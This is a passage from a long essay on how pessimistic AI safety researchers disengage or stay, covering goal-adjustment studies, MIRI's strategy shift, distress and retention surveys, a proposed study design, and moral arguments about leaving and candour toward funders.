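A later version of the analysis, with 7,241 people, gave correlations with well-being of 0.08 for letting go and 0.19 for finding new goals. If these traits follow bell curves, the chance of above-average well-being is about 52.5% for someone better than average at letting go and about 56% for someone better than average at finding new goals. The minus sign in the table means that people at risk of depression who let go more easily had slightly more symptoms. Barlow and colleagues point out that low mood could itself lead people to give up their goals.

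A larger review, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025), covered 235 studies and found mixed results for letting go of goals. People who let go more readily had less anxiety, stress and depression (r = −0.12 for these and similar problems together), but their positive well-being was no higher. They also had somewhat more physical and social impairment, a category that includes burnout (r = 0.16). Finding new goals was associated with higher well-being (r = 0.26) and fewer problems (r = −0.21). Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time. *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013) noted that most studies up to then had measured people's general tendency to let go, which tells us less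 about what happens when someone gives up a particular goal.

Well-being may also help people find new goals, since Haase et al. (2021) found that people with higher well-being later became better at finding them. Optimists also tend to find new goals more readily, with a correlation of 0.41 in the review by Riddell and colleagues. Pessimists about AI may therefore have more trouble replacing a goal they have given up, although someone can be pessimistic about AI and still be optimistic in general.

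Giving up an unattainable goal can be healthy, but whether something replaces it is a separate question and seems to matter more. People answer the questionnaires on the assumption that they have to stop pursuing a goal, whereas a researcher deciding whether to leave AI safety doesn't know whether she has to. If she wrongly concludes that the problem is hopeless, she may sleep better for the rest of her life while other people suffer the consequences.

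### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI changed direction in public, so outsiders can compare the change with the five marks. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, reconsidered its strategy over the next year or so, and started moving to communication and governance in 2023. It announced the new strategy in 2024. It said it changed direction because alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It also saw an opportunity, because ChatGPT's release had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss extinction. Under the new strategy, MIRI put most of its effort into seeking an international halt to progress toward AI smarter than humans, and continued some research.

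In mid-2022, before MIRI had its new strategy, an outsider could reasonably have thought it was giving up. An ambitious research push had produced almost nothing, yearly spending was falling from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million, and Yudkowsky had just published "Death with Dignity".

That gap now counts in MIRI's favour. It cut its research about two years before it had other work, so the attractions of policy work can hardly explain why it lost faith in research. The new work wasn't obviously more comfortable either. People who had joined to do mathematics found that MIRI now needed writers and policy analysts, and MIRI didn't know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research in 2019 would pay for the new work. It did think its new message might attract more money because the message was simpler.

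MIRI has a theory of change, in which informed voters and officials press for an agreement that gives humanity time to understand AI systems far better. The weakest step is from concern to agreement. One critic of MIRI's announcement predicted that it would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical research. MIRI's reasons imply that evidence that alignment research could succeed in time would reverse its choice, though it is hard to say which result would count.

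It is less clear whether MIRI held politics to the standard that research had failed. An international halt could also come too late. MIRI thinks catastrophe is extremely likely without one, but that doesn't make a halt more likely. Moving to politics still makes sense if it has a better chance than research. If research had one chance in a thousand of preventing catastrophe and a campaign for a halt had one in fifty, MIRI would be right to move even though both would probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people should become more intelligent before they attempt alignment, perhaps by uploading human minds to computers. One reader asked why MIRI didn't work on that directly, and another replied that uploading is many decades away while extremely dangerous AI is only a few years away.

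MIRI has since carried out much of what it planned. At the end of 2024, it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and was hiring communications staff and governance researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Around the turn of 2026, a potential donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how it could tell. An employee, speaking for himself, named the book and the early theoretical research as clear successes. He added that MIRI prefers to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, and doesn't limit itself to plans with short, easily explained steps. This makes individual projects harder to judge by their theories of change. Later in 2026, Soares was still giving interviews about extinction.

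On this record, MIRI's shift looks like a reasoned change of priorities by people who remained very pessimistic. It doesn't show why any particular employee stayed. Someone might have stayed because they found the argument for a halt convincing, or because they couldn't face looking for another job.

### Three invented researchers

Ruth, Hanne and Tomasz work on alignment, and each puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within twenty years at 40%. After a bad winter, Ruth takes four months off and mostly reads detective novels. Hanne halves her hours when her daughter is born and expects to keep them low until the girl starts school. Tomasz leaves a small theory group that pays him $90,000 a year for a company that pays $310,000, where he will test new models for dangerous abilities.

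| Question | Ruth | Hanne | Tomasz |
|---|---|---|---|
| What belief would reverse the choice? | She can't say | That her daughter would do as well without her | That the company ignores the test results |
| Did the reasons come before the relief? | No, she felt better on the first morning | Yes, she planned it for months | Unclear, he wrote them down after the offer |
| Does the new work have a theory of change? | She has no new work | Not for the hours at home | Yes |
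| Did she or he apply the same standard to unpleasant options? | She compared nothing | Yes, she costed full-time childcare | No, he ignored a similar government job at $85,000 |
| Do the person's own values endorse it? | Yes, she thinks people should rest | Yes | Yes |

Ruth does worst on the five questions but has the least to explain, because disengagement is a lasting reduction of effort and she has only rested for four months. What happens in the fifth month will matter more. People sometimes return from a long break just as miserable, because overwork wasn't the cause. If Ruth is rested, enjoys her friends and makes plans for the summer, but still can't open her old project, she may have lost hope in the project. If she feels hopeless about everything, depression is a likelier explanation, and she should see a doctor before she decides anything about alignment.

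Hanne's reduction is lasting, so she has partly disengaged, but she can state her reasons and would act on them again. She could return to full-time work without anything about AI changing. Her case would be harder to classify if she told a friend that she wanted these years with her daughter because there might not be many more. She would then be acting on an expectation of a short future, as in hedonic retreat. But wanting that time is also sensible for a parent who believes what Hanne believes, and she would spend much of it on housework rather than pleasure.

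Tomasz explains his decision best, but his case is also the most suspicious. The salary is an obvious motive, and he never looked at the government job, which by his own theory of change does much the same good. The timing of his move is weaker evidence of retreat. *You have to let go sometimes* describes an experiment in which optimistic people who felt in control of their lives gave up sooner on unsolvable anagrams if they had another task to turn to. Tomasz may likewise have doubted his theory group for years and acted only when he had somewhere to go. He could ask himself whether he would have taken the job at $90,000, though he may not know.

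His colleagues might conclude that he moved for the money. They would still have to work out whether testing models does more good than the theoretical work he left, and the answer doesn't depend on his salary. If it does, the move was right even if his reason for making it was poor.

### Reading other people's motives

Tomasz's colleagues know about the government job because he told them over lunch. Strangers usually see only the act and a public statement, which is why commentators speculated about Sharma's shares. Strangers can check whether someone has a theory of change, but rarely know when her reasons occurred to her or what she turned down.

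Some people claim to know anyway. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum writer begs employees of AI companies to quit and tells them they are smart enough to see through the wishful thinking and self-deceit around them. One commenter objected to appeals that tell people they already agree and are only lying to themselves, because he thought the right choice is often not obvious and the listener is often not self-deceived. He compared such appeals to a Christian telling an atheist that he already knows Jesus is God, or an atheist telling a Christian that she keeps her faith because it is comfortable. Listeners know these claims about their own minds are wrong, and probably stop listening.

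Another commenter replied to the same appeal with an argument it had left out. He or she put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50%, but still thought most worried employees should stay. Their replacements would probably be almost as good at making AI more capable and care far less about the danger, the commenter argued, whereas people who stay can press for a pause when enough of their colleagues are ready. This argument is convenient for anyone who likes the salary, but it could also be correct. To refute it, a critic has to show that the replacements would be worse at the job, or that employees who wait for the right moment never act.

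Accusations of self-deception are also hard to answer, because the accuser can treat a denial as further self-deception. Kunda's account gives the suspicion some support, since people don't notice the bias in their own reasoning. But the accuser can't see his own bias either, and he may have a motive for thinking that everyone who disagrees with him is dishonest.

One can argue with someone about her work without making any claim about her mind. The friend who tried to talk Coxon out of pretraining argued that it was dangerous for the world. Coxon carried on at the time, but he could consider the argument without first having to admit that he was lying to himself.

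## How common these responses are

Nobody appears to have measured how many AI safety researchers respond to pessimism in any of these ways. The closest evidence is a 2026 survey of distress, some figures on who stays in the field, and an older poll of researchers' views on its progress. This evidence puts loose upper limits on how common some of the responses are, but no useful lower limit on any of them.

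### The Clearer Thinking survey

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that Spencer Greenberg founded to help people reason and make decisions, recruited participants for an anonymous survey through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post invited people who worked, or had stopped working, on problems such as existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health to describe the psychological challenges of that work. The survey took about five minutes without the optional questions.

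Greenberg described the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The number of answers per question ranged from 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. Respondents included people who worked on factory farming and people who built up the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The table gives the figures that *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports for about 80 people.

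| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a fear of not being good enough for one's job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| The challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
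| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent chose six challenges from the list. But few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg's explanation is that work can be very hard on people without causing either disorder.

The most common complaint is nearly the opposite of disengagement, since someone who can't stop thinking about work on weekends has probably not given it up. Burnout is more ambiguous because, as Greenberg notes, the word can mean losing motivation or feeling too stressed to function, and only the first sounds like disengagement. The 52% whose effectiveness suffered may have been working as hard as before, or harder. Some respondents said that starting concrete work had made them less anxious, so distress can lead people to do more.

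Hopelessness or depression is the answer closest to despair. If the survey had randomly sampled 80 people, the 95% margin of error on 29% would be about 10 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 80) ≈ 0.10), so the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

But respondents chose whether to take part, which could distort the result by more than that. People who are struggling may be more willing than others to fill in a survey about struggling, or they may be too tired. The survey's 29% would correspond to a true share of about 17% if hopeless people were twice as likely as others to answer, and about 45% if they were half as likely.

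The headline figures also combine AI safety with other causes. If 40 of the 80 respondents worked on AI, the share of them who chose hopelessness or depression could be anywhere from zero to about 58%, depending on how many of the roughly 23 people who chose it worked on AI. A person can also feel hopeless about factory farming, or about ever getting a permanent job, without being pessimistic about AI.

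The two percentages don't show how many respondents both felt hopeless and had considered cutting back or leaving, which is the group that might be giving up in despair. All 23 hopeless respondents could be among the 36 or so who had considered it, or none could, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 29% of respondents. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 13%.

Even that group would include people who never left. Someone who spent one evening looking at other jobs has considered leaving, and someone who went from sixty hours a week to forty-five has cut back without necessarily disengaging. Greenberg wrote that 45% had "at least considered" it, and some of them may have left, since the survey was also open to former workers. Fear of death could lead a person to spend more on travel or to work later at night, and the survey did not measure which.

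### The comparison with early-career academics

It is hard to tell whether these figures are high without comparing them with figures from another profession. Kelly Bene, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared them with figures on PhD students and postdocs that a chatbot had found, and many of the numbers were close. Bene suggested that AI safety had reproduced a familiar kind of high-pressure workplace, with long hours and competition for status. Bene added that people in the field have a motive to blame their distress on the importance of their work, because that explanation is more flattering.

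Some of the chatbot's figures match their sources, but the sources measured different things. The figure of 51% of postdocs who had considered leaving comes from a survey Nature ran in June and July 2020. More than 7,600 people answered it, mostly in Europe and North America, and they too had chosen to take part. The question was about leaving active research because of work-related mental health concerns, and people answered it during the pandemic, while universities were freezing recruitment. The comment also attributes to this survey rates of 39.3% for symptoms of anxiety disorders and 26.5% for symptoms of depressive disorders. Neither number appears in Nature's editorial on the survey, which reports that 23% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work and another 26% wanted help but hadn't sought it yet.

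The 24% figure for depression comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, which pooled 16 studies of 23,469 PhD students. The comment incorrectly gives the number of studies as nine, which is the number the review pooled for its 17% anxiety figure. The loneliness comparison relies on *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 222 doctoral researchers during a German COVID-19 lockdown, when many people were lonelier than usual.

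| Problem | Clearer Thinking survey | Academics | What the academic figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% | 51% | Considered leaving research over mental health, in the pandemic |
| Depression | 29% | 24% | Clinically significant symptoms |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% | Clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | Almost 25% | Severe loneliness, in a lockdown |

The rows on depression and anxiety compare people who ticked a word on a list with people whose symptoms exceeded a clinical threshold. Many more people will tick "anxiety or worry" than would exceed such a threshold. If few of Clearer Thinking's respondents seemed to have a disorder, while about a quarter of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms of depression, people working on existential risk and similar problems may be doing better than PhD students. Settling this would require the exact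 share of the survey's respondents who scored above the threshold on each screening test, and both groups would have to take the same tests.

Results also vary widely between academic studies. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* found that 57% of its participants scored above a cutoff for moderate to severe depression. *Investigating PhD students’ wellbeing and mental health*, a study at the University of Pavia in Italy, found that 18.5% met the criteria for a mood disorder in the previous year. The range is so wide that someone could find an academic study to match almost any result.

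Someone replying to Kelly Bene's comment agreed that academics and people in AI safety are similarly distressed, but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that academics suffer from poor pay, a lack of job security and too many PhDs for the available posts. AI safety is comparatively well funded, they said, so if people in the field are just as distressed, something else must be affecting them, probably daily contact with the possibility of catastrophe.

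Kelly Bene answered that AI safety jobs are often insecure too. AI safety organisations had around 1,100 full-time jobs according to one 2025 estimate, which is probably too low, while people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, after which fellows have to apply for something else. They are also hard to get. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, and about 120 received offers.

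*Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, a review of the academic research, lists short contracts, competition, isolation and feeling like an impostor among the causes that academics give for these problems. All of these causes also occur in AI safety. Fear of extinction could still add to the distress there, because two fields can have equal rates of distress for different reasons.

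Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the stakes matter. A senior programme manager in the field thinks burnout is high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because people who believe their work could help prevent extinction always have a reason to keep going. Another forum commenter suggested that the same belief produces both the effort and the stress, since people who see a rare chance to do good change careers, work hard and then worry. If so, distressed people are often the most engaged.

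In a small 2024 survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, about two-thirds said they sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected. Seventeen of them worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to, so the problem isn't limited to people with jobs in the field. People who feel cut off while trying to enter the field may give up before they find work in it.

If insecure work causes most of the distress, many of the 45% who have considered cutting back or leaving are like Ezra, the graduate who took another job because he had bills to pay. Longer contracts would keep them in the field, whatever they expect AI to do. If fear of extinction causes most of the distress, more of the 45% may be losing hope, and longer contracts would help less.

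### Who stays in the field

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 round, it said that it had trained 446 people over four years and that about 80% of its alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security. If that figure is right, at most about a fifth of alumni, or 89 people, can have left the field to enjoy the time remaining. The real share is probably much smaller, because those 89 must include people who couldn't find a job in the field and people who preferred other work.

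MATS did not explain in the advertisement how it arrived at 80%, and the figure depends on what counts as working in the field. About three-quarters of participants go on to an extension of six to twelve months that MATS arranges. If MATS counts them as working in AI safety, the 80% partly reflects MATS's own support. MATS followed up an earlier group about five months after the programme and found 61% working full time on AI safety and another 22% doing some related work. A third were doing independent research. According to Kelly Bene, this follow-up covered only 18 people, 17% of them were unemployed, and MATS blamed the unemployment partly on a shortage of positions.

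In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a MATS survey. According to an unsigned analysis of the results, they were mostly the engaged and successful ones. A table in the analysis implies that about 101 of the 106 people it covers, or 95%, worked at an AI safety organisation. If that figure is right and the share among all alumni is 80%, people who stayed in the field were nearly five times as likely to answer as people who left. But the table is not very reliable. It lists all 18 respondents from the latest group as working at leading AI companies and 17 of the same 18 as working at AI safety organisations, and the accompanying text gives the share at AI safety organisations as only 50% to 80% or more.

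One person reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that a similar share had stayed in AI safety. The review was quick and relied on AI tools and personal judgement of what counted. About 30 of the alumni appeared to have taken jobs at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. People who take such jobs are still working on AI, but those who once thought this work was dangerous may have given up on preventing the danger.

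An exit rate of about 20% would be lower than the dropout rate in doctoral programmes, which is 30% to 50% according to the review of early-career researchers. But the comparison favours AI safety, because a doctorate takes years, while many MATS alumni finished recently and some who will eventually leave have not had time to.

Retention figures are mainly useful for measuring hedonic retreat and other disengagement that involves changing jobs. They can't show whether people who stay have disengaged. The policy analyst who gave up on the one bill she believed mattered would count as retained, as would the scientist who measures how politely chatbots decline requests.

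Some committed people also look like losses in these figures. A participant in a 2026 residency at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area workplace shared by many AI safety organisations, described a fellow resident who had arrived with good connections and a firm plan to change careers. The resident burned out quickly, partly because people talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties, and went back toward a more conventional path. People also leave because they are hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control, and saw no point in more speculative work.

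### What researchers have said about their field's progress

The only survey evidence that bears on comfortable work is indirect and dates from early 2024. AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, recruited about 125 alignment researchers through online forums and gave $40 to charity per participant. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that these researchers did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrived. Their most common response to the statement that it was on track was "somewhat disagree".

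The same researchers were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can and will do. AE Studio suspected that they favoured these because they offered tangible, measurable and prestigious progress. If so, some of this work may have been streetlighting or comfortable work. AE Studio had a stake in that interpretation, since it pursues neglected approaches itself.

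The results have other possible explanations. A researcher can think that evaluations are the best thing anyone can do this year and also that they won't be enough. Or the theorists may have been the ones who thought the field was off track, while the evaluators were content. AE Studio released its anonymised data, so anyone could check whether the same people gave both answers. They still couldn't identify comfortable work from the data, because that depends on what each researcher thinks of her own project.

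The researchers surveyed were more optimistic about making significant progress in time than they expected their colleagues to be. So someone in the field who says that everyone has secretly given up may be overestimating how gloomy the others are. However, the gloomiest people may not have filled in the survey. A reader who had started it and stopped suspected that it had attracted a junior crowd with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year.

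These answers are now out of date. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, and AI systems have improved enormously since. In February 2026, a survey asked attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median among the 59 who agreed to share their answers was 25%, so at least half of them thought this unlikely. However, people who lead organisations are a poor guide to those who disengage. In AE Studio's data, leaders of alignment organisations were unusually optimistic by temperament, and someone who has lost hope is unlikely to be running one.

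### A study that could measure the patterns

A better study would start with a list of people instead of an open invitation to take part. The list could include everyone who, on a given date two years earlier, worked for an AI safety organisation, held a fellowship or lived on a grant for such work. The researchers would then try to find each person, including those who have left the field. Fellowship programmes keep lists of their alumni, and the examination of 647 profiles shows that one determined person can learn a lot from public information.

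The questions would have to match the definitions. This is one possible set of rules for deciding who counts.

| Pattern | What a participant would have to report |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | Effort toward lowering AI risk fell by at least a third and stayed there for a year |
| Hedonic retreat | Disengagement, more time or money spent on enjoyment, and a short expected future as a main reason |
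| Comfortable work | Most working hours go to projects that she says do not bear on any problem she considers core |
| Symbolic effort | She can describe no way in which her main project could affect the outcome, and does it for what it expresses |

The cutoffs of a third and a year are arbitrary, so the study should report how the results change with other cutoffs. It should also record at the start what would make participants change their work, and later whether they changed it when those things happened. This would help separate retreat from a reasoned change of priorities better than asking for reasons afterwards.

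Every six months, participants would report their p(doom), the outcome and period it covers, and the length of their contracts. If pessimism causes people to disengage, those whose p(doom) rises should later reduce their effort more than colleagues on similar contracts whose p(doom) stays the same. If job insecurity matters more, people whose grants are about to end should reduce their effort regardless of what they believe about AI. It matters whether the rise in p(doom) comes before the disengagement, because someone who leaves may raise her p(doom) afterwards to justify having left.

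Other people could supply some of what participants leave out. A project that was recruiting in August 2026 plans to interview people in AI safety and, where possible, their relatives, partners, old friends and former colleagues about how the work has affected those relationships. A sister may have noticed that in 2024 her brother stopped talking about the future, but she can't see what he expects from his research, and he would have to consent to her interview.

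Measuring a rare response requires a large sample. If 2% of researchers were in hedonic retreat, a random sample of 80 would have about a one in five chance of including none of them (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20). Finding none would show only that the true share was probably below about 4%. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20, and the estimated share would have a margin of error of roughly 0.9 percentage points. But if the field has little more than 1,100 full-time jobs, a sample that large would include nearly everyone in it.

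Non-response would be a harder problem. In the Pavia study, 36.3% of the students approached responded. If a study of AI safety researchers had the same response rate, and 10% of respondents were doing comfortable work, the share among everyone approached could be anywhere from 4% to 67%, depending on how many non-respondents were doing the same. The researchers could narrow this range by paying non-respondents to answer just two questions, such as how many hours they now spend on AI risk and whether they expect their work to help.

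Many participants would also have a reason to lie, since few people want a funder to learn that they think their own project is irrelevant. An independent university could hold the data and withhold names from employers and funders. Randomised response would also protect participants. Each one privately tosses a coin, then answers an embarrassing question "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the overall rate can still be estimated. If 55% of participants say yes, about 50 of those percentage points come from heads and the other 5 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true answer is "yes" for about 10% of participants.

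The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 participants, the margin of error on that 10% would be about 10 points, compared with 3 points if everyone answered a direct question honestly. Randomised response might therefore be suitable for measuring comfortable work, which could be common, but it would be nearly useless for measuring hedonic retreat if only one person in fifty does it.

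Following people for five years would show most clearly whether those who disengaged returned to safety work. But people who expect superintelligence in three years, whose answers matter most, might see little point in signing up. The first round of the survey should therefore cover the previous two years, with results published immediately.

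## Whether a researcher without hope may stop

A researcher can examine her reasons honestly and still wonder whether she has a right to leave. Suppose that Lena, who has spent six years on interpretability at a small nonprofit, now puts humanity's chance of survival at 2%. She thinks her work raises that chance very slightly, and she wants to move back to her parents' farm while they can still run it. The logistic model can help her estimate how much good she would do by staying, but not whether leaving would wrong anyone.

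### The duty to prevent great harm

Singer (1972) argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that people in rich countries ought to do far more for refugees from East Bengal, and the same argument could oblige Lena to stay. His principle is that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes matter little beside a life. A stronger version requires us to give up anything not of comparable moral importance. Singer thinks that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help reduces the duty. He accepts that, as the world is, we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, but not so hard that exhaustion makes us less effective.

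Extinction would be worse than any famine, and few people have Lena's training. Singer doesn't discuss rare skills, but his principle concerns what a person has the power to do, so a strong swimmer may have to attempt rescues that others on the bank wouldn't have to.

How much Lena must give up depends on which version she accepts. *Peter Singer, Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a study guide to the essay, contrasts designer clothes, which seem fairly unimportant, with a good life for one's own child, which clearly matters. It says the principle is unclear for interests in between. Time with ageing parents seems closer to the child than to the clothes, so the weaker version probably allows Lena to leave. Under the stronger version, she must compare the farm with what her work would prevent.

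That comparison is harder for Lena than for the person at the pond, who will almost certainly save the child. She has only a tiny chance of saving anyone, and Singer gives no rule for such chances. If she multiplies her chance by the number of people alive, she may still have a strong reason to stay. If she distrusts that calculation, the principle hardly applies to her work.

Even if Lena thought her work had no effect, she wouldn't be free to go to the farm under Singer's argument. Children would still be dying of malaria, and she could take a well-paid job and give most of the money away. She would owe what everyone else in a rich country owes, which Singer thinks is a great deal.

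### The limits of that duty

Lena's brother has the same physics degree and has always designed hearing aids. Nobody blames him for never having entered AI safety, and it seems odd that her six years in the field should leave her with a heavier duty than his. Singer, who holds that people's ordinary judgements don't show his conclusion to be false, could reply that her brother is failing in his duty too. But then Lena does no worse by leaving than her brother has done all along, and anyone who blames her should blame him at least as much.

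Starting something can also create duties. If a swimmer sets off toward a drowning child and the other people on the bank go home, she is less free to turn back than if she had never set off. Lena took a job that someone else wanted, and her colleagues have planned around her. She should finish or hand over what they rely on, which might take four months, but that doesn't oblige her to stay for twenty years.

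Some philosophers doubt that morality should govern a whole life. *Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) describes a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels or play the oboe, and a life without any such interests may seem "strangely barren". Wolf thinks people can have good non-moral reasons for these interests and needn't offer those reasons as excuses. She even finds it misleading to say that we are *permitted* to live less than perfectly moral lives, because not everything we do needs moral permission.

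Wolf's essay helps Lena less than it might seem, because it is about which lives are worth aspiring to. Someone can admire an oboist and still think he should put down his oboe to pull a child from a pond. Wolf does conclude that any plausible moral theory must recognise some acts as good to do but not wrong to omit, though she doesn't say whether another decade of alignment research is one of them. She is also less troubled by people who give up a great deal for one passion, such as Olympic swimming, than by moral saints. A researcher who loves her problem may resemble the swimmer more than the saint. In *Saints*, Adams (1984) replied that saints have rarely been dull and have joys other people never know. That may encourage someone who still enjoys the work, but Lena no longer does.

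In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams objected to the demand for constant calculation. People build their lives around commitments to a person, a cause or a career, and he thought it absurd to expect them to give these up whenever doing so would increase total satisfaction. Lena may be committed to her parents in this way. A man who just wants longer weekends probably has no such commitment and would need another defence. By the same argument, a researcher who has built her life around AI safety may stay in it even if someone shows her that she would save more people by going into banking. Williams added that seriousness need not mean persistence, so Lena can have been entirely serious about alignment for six years and then stop.

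Williams thought that other considerations can outweigh a person's commitments. In one example, Jim, a traveller, can save a group of captives only by killing one of them himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that he should. If Lena were the only person who could prevent extinction, the farm would be a poor reason to leave.

Williams also worried that general duties to do good leave no room for acts that are neither right nor wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* quotes his complaint that a person who accepts such duties can do what she wants only by inventing "a duty to myself". Researchers do something similar when they justify every holiday by the work they will do afterwards. The holiday may well improve the work, but a researcher who lets herself rest only for that reason can't justify resting once she thinks the work is hopeless.

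Lena seems free to leave unless she accepts a principle as strict as Singer's stronger one, and under that principle most of her critics would be acting wrongly too. Her more specific duties come from the money she has accepted and the people who rely on her.

### Candour toward funders and colleagues

Viktor, who sits at the next desk, is as pessimistic as Lena, but he stays. He has a $90,000 grant to build a benchmark that he now considers useless. In his renewal application, he argues that the benchmark will make AI safer, which he doesn't believe.

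Besides taking his funder's money, Viktor misleads her. She reads his cheerful progress reports as evidence that the approach is promising, so she may pay for three more projects like it, and a student who reads them may spend two years on the same idea. Lena's departure misleads nobody and frees her salary for someone else. Viktor's conduct is harder to defend than Lena's, although he looks more dedicated, and that would be true even if she spent the rest of her life on a beach at her own expense.

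Viktor can be honest without resigning. He may be wrong about the benchmark, or his funder may already think it's unlikely to matter and want it anyway. He could write to her, "I now think there is less than a one in a thousand chance that this matters, for two reasons. Should I continue, change the project or return what's left?" If she tells him to continue, he isn't deceiving her. A company that pays him to measure politeness because its customers like polite chatbots also gets what it paid for, whatever he thinks about extinction.

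A pessimistic researcher needn't tell his funder every time he feels gloomy. If he thinks his benchmark is useless on Thursday but feels better after a weekend's sleep, she would learn nothing about the benchmark from hearing this. His p(doom) is his own business unless it affects the project. But he owes her an explanation once he has settled on a belief that contradicts what he told her to get the money. He should tell a colleague even sooner if the colleague is about to spend a year building on his results.

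Viktor could lose his income and perhaps his visa if he is honest. That might excuse a few months of silence while he looks for another job, but hardly silence through three renewals. Funders could make honesty easier by promising several months' pay to anyone who reports that their own project isn't working. If they fund only researchers who express confidence, they will encourage the others to hide their doubts.

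### Discouragement and replaceability

When Lena leaves, other people may lose heart. Singer observes that what people do depends very much on what those around them do and expect. If Lena's departure makes each of four colleagues ten percentage points more likely to leave, the field loses another 0.4 of a researcher on average. But a colleague who stays without hope can also discourage the same four people every day.

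Their departure also isn't a loss if Lena's reasons are good and apply to them. She can help them judge by telling them whether a method failed, she is tired, or she wants to be with her parents. People who hear nothing may assume the worst. If she pretended to be hopeful to keep them working, she would deprive them of information they need for their own decisions.

If Lena quits, someone else may want her job, since far more people apply to MATS than it can take. But she is harder to replace if timelines are short. Suppose her employer takes six months to fill the job and the new researcher does 90% as much good. Over five years, the field loses half a year of her work during the vacancy and another 0.45 years afterwards, or 19% of what she would have done. If only one year remains before superintelligence, the field loses 55%.

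The estimate leaves out the work that the replacement would otherwise have done. Hiring him from an online shop adds a person to the field, but hiring him from another alignment project leaves a vacancy there. A newcomer is also easier to replace than someone who can run a research team. A hopeful replacement might do more than Lena would have in her present mood.

Singer's argument about bystanders doesn't rule out this reasoning. He accepts that a duty can shrink when other people actually help, as when earlier donors have already given most of what the refugees need, but not just because they *could* help. So Lena should find out whether her employer would hire someone else. If it would close the position instead, the applicants for MATS make little difference to her duty.

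Being replaceable doesn't always excuse what a person does. Another of Williams's examples is George, a chemist who badly needs work and can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought the utilitarian advice to accept was wrong because it neglects George's own convictions. Viktor likewise can't defend his application by saying that the next applicant would have written something just as insincere.

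### Support for staying or leaving

Leave and sabbaticals can help people who are exhausted, and they let someone find out whether she misses the work before she resigns. They do less for a person who comes back rested but still thinks her project can't succeed. An employer could pay her for three months while she looks for different work, inside or outside the field, and offer to consider rehiring her if her views change.

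Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit, runs an online therapy programme called the CBT Lab for what it calls "ambitious altruists", including people in AI safety. CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Groups of five or six meet for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks. A trained volunteer leads each group, supervised by a clinical psychologist. With reading and exercises, the programme takes about five hours a week, and participants pay what they can.

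Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead says that the programme could add 4 to 8 productive hours a week. The organisation claimed 5 to 9 hours for the 42 people who took part in 2023, and about 8 hours, including about 6 of "impactful" work, for the 2025 participants. All of these figures come from the organisation that runs the programme and raises money for it.

Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab Amplifies Effective Altruists' Impact* describes the method behind the 2024 figure. Participants filled in a questionnaire before the programme and again in its twelfth week. On average, they reported working 2.7 more hours a week and rated themselves about 19% more productive, which Rethink Wellbeing converted into another 5.2 hours. About two-thirds of the claimed 8 hours therefore comes from participants' ratings of their own productivity, and nobody measured their output. The conversion also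 implies an average working week of about 27 hours, so most participants were probably not recovering from sixty-hour weeks.

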